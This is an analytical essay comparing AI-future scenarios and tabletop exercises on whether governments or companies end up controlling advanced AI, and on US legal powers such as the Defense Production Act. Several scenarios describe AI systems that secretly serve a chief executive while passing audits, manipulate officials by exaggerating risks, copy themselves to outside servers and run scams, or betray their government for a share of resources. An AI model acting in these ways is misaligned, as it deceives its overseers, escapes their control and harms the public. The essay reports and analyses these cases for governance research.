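The committee still matters, especially in the 2028 election. Its members support different candidates, and they decide to give both major parties the same access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise leak the story. The opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. This satisfies most voters, and he wins.

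By then the US and China have a peace treaty. The Chinese AI is misaligned and has secretly betrayed its government in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 a bloodless coup in China leads to elections, and countries start to join a world government that is obviously under American control.

In this ending, life is very good for most people, and humans are still in charge, though only a few of them. The team's summary calls the final stage the "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and says that the committee, thankfully, uses its power in ways largely good for the world.

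### When the government can choose between companies

OpenBrain's lead gives it a strong position in all these negotiations. Kokotajlo and colleagues place the other developers three to nine months behind, so a president who wants to beat China has to work with OpenBrain. Veld's scenario of early 2026, on the AI Futures Project website, removes this advantage by having two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 only a month behind.

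The early steps are similar to those in *AI 2027*, except that the White House puts military and intelligence staff into all three companies. Congress also does more, passing a law after an AI's faulty software update kills four hospital patients. The law makes the companies give the Department of Energy their most advanced models' weights for security evaluations. In October, when the memo about Agent-4 is leaked, Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in a private merger. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, and NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes its president.

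The President then orders the two remaining companies' AIs to test each other, with the Department of Energy in charge. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides that it can't let an AI continue if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and its joint committee make the equivalent decision.

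In November the Americans discover that China has overtaken them. The President wants to pool computing power under the Defense Production Act, and has to decide whether to merge Elaris into OpenBrain or OpenBrain into Elaris. Elaris's AI looks more trustworthy, so he has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee only after this.

In Veld's scenario, the government doesn't run either company, but it decides which company's executives will matter. I expect this power would influence both companies long before the President used it, since each would know he could choose the other.

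Besides changing the level of competition, Veld assumes that the government reacts more competently and that making AI safe is slightly easier, so the extra state power may be partly due to those assumptions.

Choosing the right company doesn't protect the government's position. Copies of Agent-4 survive where the government can't reach them, and other countries start to use them. The United States ends up in a settlement that leaves three quarters of the resources in space to two misaligned AIs.

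### Why the team wrote a hybrid

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and threw out the draft and started again many times. In doing so, they drew on their tabletop exercises and on outside comments, including some from dozens of AI governance experts. They don't offer a theory of why companies and governments would end up sharing control.

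AI 2027 and its notes suggest that the government and OpenBrain bargain over control because each could badly hurt the other, but only by hurting itself too. The White House can stop OpenBrain but fears losing to China if it does. OpenBrain can build the AI, but it needs the government's help to guard against spies and, later, to get other companies' chips. The other chief executives get a share of control too, because they could tie up the President's plan in court. This explanation seems to me the most convincing part of the scenario, and it doesn't depend on the exact type of contract or the number of votes.

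Only one half of the hybrid, the Oversight Committee, is part of the team's best guess about what would happen, since it appears before the story splits. The other half, the merger of the companies with their leaders' consent, happens only in the slowdown ending. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, which they found more difficult.

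The bargain also depends on speed. Only nine months pass between the golden goose conversation and the pooling of computing power, which leaves little time for a lawsuit, a new law or an election. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less well grounded after 2026, when nearly all the political steps happen. It also says that AI could plausibly take up to five times as long as in the story to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything. If the politics slowed in proportion, the nine months would become almost four years, and Congress and the courts would probably play a much larger part.

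When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending, but they think slowing down is better than racing. They consider the slowdown ending's technical assumptions optimistic. In an appendix, they describe that ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through, with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They add that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they invite the companies to write a ten-page scenario of their own.

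## How do chief executives keep control in company-led scenarios?

The chief executive in *AI 2027* ends up sharing power with a government committee. In Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, which has the same company and dates, the chief executive anticipates the committee and schemes to make sure it won't matter. In most other company-led scenarios, the chief executive doesn't need to scheme because the government never seriously tries to take over.

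### The executive who acts first

Kastner makes four assumptions:

- Researchers solve alignment in time, so the best AIs have the goals that their developers intend.
- Checking an AI's goals is harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- Its chief executive wants power and decides to take it when he gets the chance.

Kastner admits some tension between the first two assumptions. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure they had given it the right ones. He thinks it is still fairly common at the leading AI companies to hold both, while safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment. He leaves readers to decide how dubious the fourth assumption is. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever took the possibility seriously. In an email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit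 against Sam Altman, he called it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

In July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI coders that are better than any human, and its chief executive thinks superintelligence is imminent. He founded the company hoping to cure cancer, fix the climate and perhaps make people immortal. Officials frustrate him by treating AI as a fairly normal technology, but he is more afraid of what they will do once they stop treating it that way. They might nationalize OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. Kastner mentions the precedent of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him. The chief executive wants to keep the government out, both because he wants a good future for humanity and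 because he likes being in control.

In August the White House starts to grasp how fast AI is progressing, and officials call for more oversight. OpenBrain's chief executive stalls them with arguments about the race with China. Meanwhile, he secretly makes the company's AI loyal to him, though to everyone else it seems to follow the company's Spec. He hasn't decided whether or how to use this loyalty, but he thinks he may not get another chance to secure it.

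Later in 2027, an adviser tells the President that the country wouldn't let private companies control nuclear weapons and shouldn't let them control superhuman AI hackers either. The President signs an executive order creating an Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain representatives, which reports to him. The committee now makes the company's decisions by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access to the AI. Several members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

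In early 2028 the committee lobbies for a single American project, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. The rival chief executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive, their old competitor, and demand that their own AIs examine his for hidden loyalties. The government agrees, and the examination finds none. The rivals still aren't convinced, but officials see their suspicions as envy, which is partly right.

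By late 2028, OpenBrain's AI is advising nearly every ambitious person. It writes their speeches and suggests their tweets, but it gives better help to the chief executive and his allies. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He could probably stage a military coup, but he doesn't need one. He gradually replaces the President's advisers with his own people and becomes something like a Japanese shogun, with the President as a powerless emperor. When China wants to divide up Earth and space, its diplomats negotiate with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands.

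On paper, this is close to state absorption. A committee that reports to the President governs the company, and a federal order has put most of the country's AI computing power behind it. But the chief executive keeps control in practice, because the AI would take his side in any disagreement with the government. The government's intervention even helps him, since he could not have ordered his rivals to give up their data centres. The timing of officials' involvement matters more here than their titles, because the committee arrived a few months too late and he would have had a much harder time if it had been watching the company's training in July.

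His position is vulnerable because, unlike an openly powerful executive's, it depends on nobody finding out. At least in the first months, the government still has the army, the courts and physical access to the data centres. A committee that learned the truth in late 2027 could presumably shut the AI down and go back to an older one.

### What a hidden loyalty is

Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A spy is one person, but a company could derive an entire AI workforce from a few compromised systems. If those systems also design their successors, the loyalty can spread to AIs the conspirator never touched, and eventually to those the military buys.

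*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal AI more exactly, as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a company executive, a foreign state or another powerful actor. Secret loyalty differs from misalignment, in which the AI has goals that nobody chose. It also differs from an open loyalty, such as a published Spec that puts the chief executive at the top of the chain of command, because customers, journalists and legislators can object to a loyalty they know about.

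Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. According to the position paper, researchers can already train them into models with public weights, in forms that auditors miss when they see only the model's answers. The paper also mentions a leading commercial model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A widely used AI was thus giving one person's opinions special weight, though this is very far from a coup.

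Secrecy may not be necessary. Kastner suggests that a chief executive could get much the same result from a Spec that is vague about whom the AI ultimately obeys. People who notice the vagueness might be loyal to him or feel powerless to intervene. He could also have better access to the best AI than anyone else. These versions seem to need less technical skill and nerve than the one in the story, and a government that looked only for hidden loyalties would miss them.

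### How plausible is the plot?

The AI Futures Project's figures of 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator assume that humans avoid an AI takeover. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is as likely as not, the overall chance is half that, or 1% to 10%. The figures exclude takeovers by a president and takeovers by several people together, and the team says including group takeovers would raise the probability. They also exclude cases in which a chief executive keeps the final say over the leading AI without becoming a dictator. Because they cover only this one extreme form of company control, they are little help in judging how likely companies are to keep control in general.

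In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought report, put the risk of any AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought that an executive might never do anything so egregious, and that the plan might fail technically. If the attempt and its technical success each have a 40% chance, the chance of a coup is 16%. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president could make the attempt.

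In the last part of Kastner's scenario, the AI makes the chief executive powerful through slightly biased social media and a little sabotage. One commenter doubted that methods this subtle could raise someone's odds of becoming dictator more than about tenfold. An executive who started with a chance of one in a thousand would then have only about one in a hundred. The commenter didn't think TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, and expected those losing out to notice if an AI pushed much harder.

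Kastner replied that he had imagined an AI with superhuman political skill. He thought that even an AI only as good as the best human politicians might succeed if it knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The chief executive also starts with money and prestige, and can take credit for much of the good that the AI does. After learning how good at politics the AI in *AI 2027* is supposed to be, the critic agreed that it would probably succeed. But the critic also argued, I think rightly, that if taking credit for the AI's benefits would give an executive a serious chance of ruling anyway, the hidden loyalty is a distraction from the main problem.

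Nobody knows how much an AI could achieve through political skill. One commenter saw plenty of research on nudging large groups of people but no evidence that AI could get particular powerful people to do specific things. But a reader said the 2023 fight over OpenAI's leadership, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days, might easily have gone differently. If power struggles are often that close, a small push from an AI could be enough to change the outcome.

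This argument is about how the chief executive comes to rule the country, but he controls the AI well before that. Even if he never gains political power, the committee is still giving orders to an AI that obeys him. Doubts about the earlier steps therefore matter more for whether a company can keep control.

One of these doubts is that the company might get caught. Davidson told AXRP that a president can put loyal AI into the government and army in plain sight, claiming a legitimate reason at each step, while a company has to hide what it is doing. Somebody might invent a better test for secret loyalty five years later and try it on a stored copy of the model. He suspected that for most of the intelligence explosion, an executive who asked about the plan would be told he might well get caught. He also doubted that one secretly loyal AI could easily take control of the armed forces, which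 would use hundreds of different AI systems and have their own people looking for flaws.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more basic objection that a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government project or an international one, because the company's own government has far more force and can monitor and seize it. Kastner's story doesn't really contradict this, since his President does step in but fails because the monitoring was poor. The objection is convincing if the government knows what is happening inside the company, but much less so if it relies on weekly briefings from the chief executive.

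The plot is also dangerous for the executive, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to him might be hiding goals of its own. Kastner notes that the two cases look basically identical from the outside until the AI turns on him. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, thought this should deter people with comfortable lives, since even a one in twenty chance of hastening an AI takeover is pretty bad. Davidson was less hopeful. He said that a company that has decided its AI is safe enough to sell has already accepted most of that risk. But he agreed that an executive planning a coup would probably want to spread the AI faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment might hold him back.

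The assumption of a single leader may be the easiest to get wrong. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, partly because they are unlikely to appear in several companies at once. If one company's AI secretly serves its chief executive, a competitor's AI probably doesn't, and the two can check each other's work. Investigators would also have a short list of suspects, perhaps 25 people if they leave out ordinary insiders. In Kastner's story, the rivals' AIs do check OpenBrain's, but they are three to six months behind and can no longer match its abilities. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, so he doesn't expect such checks to be enough. In the much closer race that Veld describes, a hidden loyalty would be harder to hide from rivals.

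### Keeping control without a plot

Most chief executives in these stories keep control without a conspiracy. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In four of the scenarios, companies keep running the leading AI without any conspiracy. The scenarios are more independent of *AI 2027* than Kastner's is, although Kokotajlo and Davidson both gave advice or comments. The fictional leading company is called FrontierAI, and the reason the government doesn't take it over differs from story to story.

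In "Plateau", defence analysts in Washington come to believe that AI won't give anyone a decisive military edge, and AI becomes one priority among many for officials. FrontierAI stays independent because nobody badly wants to control it. In one ending, its main trouble comes from investors, who abandon AI after the company's largest training run disappoints.

In "Big AI", the technology is very useful but not decisive in war, and the American government is fairly content with the companies. Executives persuade the President that models with public weights are a security risk, and the resulting restrictions hurt open competitors and benefit the five dominant firms. In one ending, these firms quietly divide up the world market while American growth rises by a percentage point. European governments are much less content, but they depend on foreign companies. When the EU refuses to weaken its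 rules, the firms start pausing their services, and Europe scrambles to keep essential digital systems running.

In "Diplomacy", defence officials see that military AI matters, but the government is slow to act because they don't know what the companies' unreleased models can do and are occupied with a crisis in the Middle East. During a trial of a military AI, an audit finds that it keeps recommending strategies that favour the company that made it. Then one of FrontierAI's models copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. Governments respond with summits, limits on releases and, in the happier ending, a treaty. Under the treaty, companies can build models up to an agreed level of capability if they get a licence, accept inspections and pay a 25% tax. They still own and run the AI,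 but the treaty's members decide how powerful it may become.

"Take-off" is the closest of the five to *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese governments think they are in an existential contest, and the Centre for Future Generations has them support "national champions" instead of creating cumbersome state projects. The companies get subsidies, chips and classified data. In the United States, officials join company boards and the National Security Agency vets staff, which the companies accept because they prefer partnership to regulation. By 2028 the President is worried about FrontierAI's power, and offers its chief executive government contracts and fewer legal obstacles if he releases the company's best internal AI to the public. The chief executive resists until the AI itself persuades him. The company formally keeps control, but its leaders increasingly follow their AI's recommendations,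 and by 2030 they mostly just approve them.

Company control can also result from how a scenario is designed. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's GO-Science, contains five futures meant for testing policies, so it leaves out any policy intervention. The absence of state takeovers in these futures is therefore not evidence that governments will stay out. In "U.S. Companies Lead the Way", from RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, the American government continues to let private firms develop the technology.

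A company may even ask for government support. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants learned that China was planning a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, and then that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct government support. The participants emphasized that the government needed to understand the technology better and have a framework for working with companies. Support under such a framework could leave the company in charge, but it would also make the company more dependent on the government.

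These ways of keeping control give a chief executive little protection if the government changes its mind, as it does in "Arms race", the exception among the Centre's five scenarios. In 2026, FrontierAI shows the National Security Council a model that independently finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The President concludes that AI will be decisive in war and starts a secret partnership, known to only 200 people, in government-owned data centres. FrontierAI asks to be the only company involved, but the President brings in all three leading labs.

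## What sends a story down one branch and not the other?

In "Arms race", from the Centre for Future Generations, an AI that is good at hacking leads to a secret government programme, but in *AI 2027* such an AI leads only to extra security terms in OpenBrain's contract. Which branch a story takes depends a lot on who hears about an alarming event, what they already believe and what else they could do, as well as on the event itself.

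The table compares six triggers and then four brakes, which are considerations that hold officials back. A dash means the factor has no clear effect on who controls the AI.

| Trigger or brake | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Kastner | Veld | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights or a spy scandal | Helps to launch The Project | Government security staff, then clearances for employees | — | Government security staff in three companies | — |
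| Alarming capability or accident | Officials start to see AI as a weapon | Nationalization considered and rejected | Officials want oversight; the chief executive stalls | Companies must hand over weights for testing | "Arms race": secret government programme |
| Foreign rival close behind | Strengthens the case for government command | Race ending: no pause. Slowdown ending: OpenBrain gets its rivals' computing power | Gives the chief executive an argument against oversight | A rival gets OpenBrain's computing power | "Take-off": state support for private champions |
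| Evidence of misalignment | — | Leak leads to a joint committee | — | Leak leads to tests, then a shutdown order | "Diplomacy": summits and, in one ending, a treaty |
| Fear of the company's power | An argument for The Project | A further reason for the committee | A committee that reports to the President | — | "Take-off": President presses for a public release |
| Public anger | — | Adds to the pressure to slow down | — | — | "Plateau": ban on publishing large models |
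| Brake: losing talent and speed | — | No nationalization | — | — | "Take-off": no state project |
| Brake: staff loyalty | — | Chief executive keeps his job | — | — | — |
| Brake: company cooperation | Labs merge without a seizure | President shields OpenBrain from regulation | — | — | "Take-off": officials join company boards |
| Brake: legal doubt | — | Rival executives get places in the project | — | — | — |

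A close foreign rival has the least predictable effect. Fear of China helps the government take charge in Aschenbrenner's scenario, but in Kastner's it helps the chief executive keep officials out. People can cite China as a reason for a takeover or for leaving the companies alone, depending on which they already want.

Public anger has less effect on who controls the developer than one might expect. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's net favourability falls towards minus 40%, but the company still runs its own affairs until somebody leaks the safety memo. In one ending of "Plateau", people protest in major capitals after criminals use freely available models for automated hacking, and governments respond by banning the publication of large models' weights. Taking over the developer would have been useless by then, since anyone could already have a copy of the models.

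### One theft, two outcomes

Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs would help launch The Project. In *AI 2027*, the theft of OpenBrain's best model leads only to tighter security.

Which branch a story takes depends partly on what officials believe when the news arrives. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, officials are by then largely convinced that AGI is close. In *AI 2027*, they still rank AI second to whatever crisis is under way, perhaps an arms build-up around Taiwan, and don't agree that AGI is probably imminent until three months later.

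In *AI 2027*, White House officials have just discussed nationalization and rejected it on the advice of tech industry leaders. Aschenbrenner gives no comparable role to advisers who want the companies left alone. His spy scandal also reaches a much larger audience and gives every senator a strong opinion. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reports the theft to the White House, and the notes describe Congress as too slow, too divided and "too out of the loop" to intervene. A president who learns of a theft in private has less need to respond dramatically.

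Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* also disagree about how hard it is to secure a model. Aschenbrenner suspects that only a government project could reliably stop China from stealing a model's weights. The notes to *AI 2027* describe a fairly cheap fix that provides a good deal of protection. The next model's weights fill about 10 terabytes, so OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, and a similar theft would now take more than three months. China could still try a larger operation, with a billion dollars and a thousand specialists, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect it in advance. If that is right, the government can deal with much of the danger without running the company.

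The speed of AI progress also matters. Aschenbrenner wants about two years to secure the labs and build a merged team. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI better than any human at AI research seven months after the theft. Officials can add a clause to a contract in seven months, but they would struggle to set up a new national laboratory.

The same theft might well have had a different result if it had happened in October 2027, because by then the public knows about the misaligned AI and the White House is already considering replacing OpenBrain's chief executive.

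### What a trigger in a story can show

A scenario's writer invents both the theft and the President's reaction, so the story shows that the writer finds this sequence plausible, but not how often a theft would lead to a takeover. Estimating that would require many thefts, including those after which officials did little. Such cases are rarely written because they make poor stories. Counting entries in the table wouldn't help either, since three of its five columns describe *AI 2027* or stories built on it.

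Exercises are a better test, because organisers can give different groups the same crisis. But few results are published, and counts of how often players choose a state takeover are especially hard to find.

RAND ran its exercise about a Chinese AGI programme six times. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity leaned towards an understanding with China. All the players had received the same intelligence reports, so their disagreement supports the idea that beliefs matter more than the trigger.

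In another RAND exercise, run four times, 10 to 16 people spent two hours advising the President about a huge cyberattack, which turned out to be the work of AI agents outside anyone's control. Many players pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with the labs to understand the attack. So even in an emergency caused by AI, officials might need the companies' help more than their property. But the exercise was designed to find out what information and plans officials would need, and its organisers put off looking for trends until they had many more runs.

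The most useful numbers come from a three-hour forecasting workshop described in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy assumed that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. They then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build it. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also obtained the finished model to use as it saw fit.

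The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts said 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants divided the total between five forms:

- 14% for a government-led consortium of several labs
- 9% for a single private contractor
- 4% for a government laboratory
- 4% for nationalizing a company midway through the work
- 3% for legally compelling a company to build the AI

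Nationalization and compulsion together make up only about a fifth of the total. These participants thought that if the government led, it would probably do so with the companies' agreement.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also showed the group data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the important AI developments, and none of the 35 involved nationalization. Weighting all five categories of innovation equally produced an estimate of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the group stayed far below that figure, and the discussion changed few minds. With so few participants and such wide intervals, the group's 34% forecast is best taken to mean that a government-led project is less likely than not but quite possible.

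Under the strict definition, both endings of *AI 2027* would count as private development, even the one in which the President later oversees the whole project. This is because OpenBrain still decides what to train in June 2027, when its AI is already speeding up research tenfold. A broader Metaculus question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), stood at 20% among 82 forecasters in October 2025. It covered any American AI company or project, but only until the end of 2028, so the two figures can't really be compared.

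### What holds officials back

The fear that nationalization would drive away talent and slow development has the most support outside the stories. One workshop participant thought many employees might resign in protest, and another thought nationalization might stifle innovation. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, for instance because it believes in markets or lacks its own experts. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke called a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They expected government control to grow gradually.

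The risk of losing researchers might deter a state takeover even in China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that Beijing can compel its companies much more easily than Washington can, but that a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to chips. On this view, China has good reason to steer its labs without seizing them, which makes the early Chinese nationalization in *AI 2027* look less natural than it does in the story.

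*AI 2027* is the only scenario in which staff loyalty protects a chief executive. Such loyalty could plausibly hold back a state takeover, but that depends on employees having somewhere else to work. A workshop participant suggested that people who didn't want to work for the government might move to another company or a foreign competitor. Once the President has closed the five leading rivals' AGI projects, as happens in the slowdown ending, leaving OpenBrain would mean leaving the frontier of American AI. The threat to resign would then be much weaker, though employees could still refuse to explain how things work.

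Cooperation with the White House makes outright nationalization less likely, but can make a less overt form of state absorption more likely. A company that gives officials most of what they want removes their reason to seize it, but gives up some control in the process. Two workshop participants thought a lab might well sign a contract voluntarily, partly for the money and legal protection and partly because refusing could bring harsher measures later.

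A government's past support for a developer can make it harder for officials to act against the company. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about a fictional model that criminals use for cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure. An American president who had spent a year protecting OpenBrain from regulation could face the same embarrassment.

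The notes to *AI 2027* dismiss the courts as an obstacle to the White House, but the rival chief executives can still bargain with the threat of a lawsuit. An executive who could delay the President's plan by six months might get a seat in the project, even if the government would eventually have won in court. The Cairo Review gives the law more weight. It lists compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional questions that nobody could resolve quickly, and expects them to keep American control indirect unless a sudden jump in capability changes that.

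### Acting before control is settled

A scenario can have a strong trigger for a state takeover and little to prevent one, but still end in company control if the state acts too late, as in Kastner's scenario.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran a scenario exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives received a paper beforehand with several scenarios for 2030, then discussed them in groups.

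In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe two versions of a world in which several superintelligences exist and obey their owners. In one, governments either leave the companies alone or try to take control and fail, and the companies then use their AI to influence the governments. In the other, the American and Chinese governments recognise how important superintelligence is and merge their companies under state control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should bring the companies under democratic control before the companies have superintelligence.

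The group that discussed the company version was less sure that governments would act in time. Some participants expected governments to attempt a takeover once the strategic importance of superintelligence was fully clear. Three of the eleven people in the American workshop thought the government was more likely to acquire a powerful AI after a company had built it. Officials may therefore be most willing to act when, according to Kastner and to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, it could be too late.

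The Canadian evidence is thin. The organisers supplied the scenarios, including who controlled the AI in each. They published no votes, so "some participants" could mean three people or ten.

A late takeover can still succeed, but the later the state acts, the more it depends on the AI being what the company says it is. If the AI faithfully follows a published Spec and officials can get a copy of the weights, the President can step in after the company has finished. He is too late if the AI secretly serves the chief executive, or if it is misaligned and serves nobody. The company could also have used an obedient AI to gain so much influence over the government that nobody in office wants to step in.

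### One leader or several

Three companies are close rivals in Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, and the President has more leverage over them than over a single leading company. But when companies are nearly equal, taking over any one of them is also less useful, because the others would carry on.

A close race between companies points towards a joint project. Four participants in the workshop expected the government to avoid picking a winner and to draw on experts from several companies, which helps explain why they thought a consortium was the most likely form of government leadership. Two others warned that old rivals might work together badly. Aschenbrenner's forecast that labs will merge fits a close race. It would fit less well if one company were a year ahead, since that company would gain little from merging and the government could just hire it.

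The Canadian groups provide weak evidence in the same direction. Nationalization was a key theme for the group that imagined several companies with superintelligence. The group that imagined a single American superintelligence expected one company's chief executive to have ultimate control, although some members foresaw power struggles that could end in nationalization or a military coup.

Having few leading developers can also be a result of a takeover rather than a cause. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list nationalization and forced mergers among the reasons a country might have only a few leading developers. A scenario that ends with one dominant project may have begun with five, so its final arrangement is weak evidence of the conditions that led to the takeover.

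### How fast AI moves compared with the government

Rapid progress helps companies keep control at first. Four workshop participants thought an AI that speeds up research tenfold might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan to build one. One added that officials might not find this ability very striking. An AI that designs a biological weapon would frighten a cabinet more than one that makes AI researchers more productive, though the second may lead to the first.

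The Cairo Review lists a loss of visibility among its triggers for state control, which happens when officials discover a large training run or a jump in ability too late or can't evaluate it themselves. OpenBrain avoids this for most of *AI 2027* by keeping officials informed. This apparent concession means that the White House seldom feels shut out.

Once officials are frightened, rapid AI progress makes state control more likely, because it pushes them to use powers the President already has, as in the pooling of computing power in *AI 2027*.

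Slow progress doesn't favour a takeover either, since officials lose interest, as they do in "Plateau". The Project seems to require progress fast enough to alarm the government but slow enough to leave it time to build something.

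## By what means could the US government take over an AI company?

Presidents in these scenarios usually rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA) when they move against AI companies. The government could use the act to exert a lot of power over an AI company, but it is a poor tool for taking one over, and the government's legal position weakens the closer it comes to outright seizure.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

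Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that military orders for goods such as steel would be filled before civilian ones. The government can still label an order as necessary for national defence, and any firm able to fill it must accept it and put it ahead of other work. Customers who have to wait can't sue the firm for damages. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the prison term could deter its chief executive.

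The allocation power is broader, since it lets the President decide how much of a material, service or facility goes to each use. Before he can control the civilian market in a material, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. He could probably make these findings for AI chips in a crisis.

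The Act also lets competing firms make voluntary agreements to work together for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. This provision gets little attention in the scenarios, but it may be the most useful part of the Act for the merger of labs that Aschenbrenner predicts, because rivals who pooled their research without it would risk an antitrust case.

The government could plausibly use the Defense Production Act's allocation power to make a cloud company reserve most of its chips for a defence project, even a privately run one. A forced sale of computing power, as in *AI 2027*, is harder to justify. The Act originally let the government requisition property, but the sections that allowed this have expired, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A president whose opponents were willing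 to sue would therefore do better to have the chips reserved than to force their sale, though the difference would hardly matter if the intelligence explosion lasted only a year.

The government's power to force a company to hand over a model is more doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two possible demands. The government could demand the existing model without the contract terms that restrict its use, or it could demand that the company retrain the model to remove its safety limits. The government would describe the first as the same product on different terms, while the company would call it a product it has never sold. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand one. The government could argue that the Act covers retraining, because its definition of services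 includes developing critical technology. But Rozenshtein, a law professor, is unsure that courts would accept this argument, because they expect Congress to be clear when it grants major powers.

Precedents don't settle whether the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make an AI company hand over its model weights or drop its terms of use. In 2020 President Trump used the DPA to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made but was already preparing to make. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. An AI company's ban on using its models in autonomous weapons is arguably one of those terms. AI companies also mostly sell access to their models, not copies of the weights, so an order for the weights of an unreleased model, the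 kind a frightened president would most want, would be for something the company has never supplied.

### The steel mills and the price of a lab

The main obstacle to seizing a company without Congress's approval is a 1952 Supreme Court ruling. When steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' executives kept running the mills on the government's behalf. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful, because a president's authority for such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and neither gave Truman that authority.

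The DPA still gave the president seizure powers at the time, but the government told the Court that they were too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. A president facing an intelligence explosion would probably object to any procedure for the same reasons, and the DPA no longer provides those powers.

In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has approved his action and weakest when he acts against its will. He called the area in between, where Congress has been silent, a "zone of twilight." A president who seized an AI lab would say he was in this zone, since Congress has never dealt with the question. The lab would answer that Congress let the seizure powers lapse.

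The ruling might protect an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers. Truman gave the mills back, and the owners had lost very little. A government that held an AI lab for two months could also return the buildings, but it would have had time to copy the model weights and study the research. A judge could order officials to delete their copies, though it would be hard to check that they had.

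If Congress authorized a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which normally means market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property, so copying a company's weights might also require compensation. The government can usually take property before paying for it, so this requirement would make nationalization expensive but wouldn't necessarily delay it.

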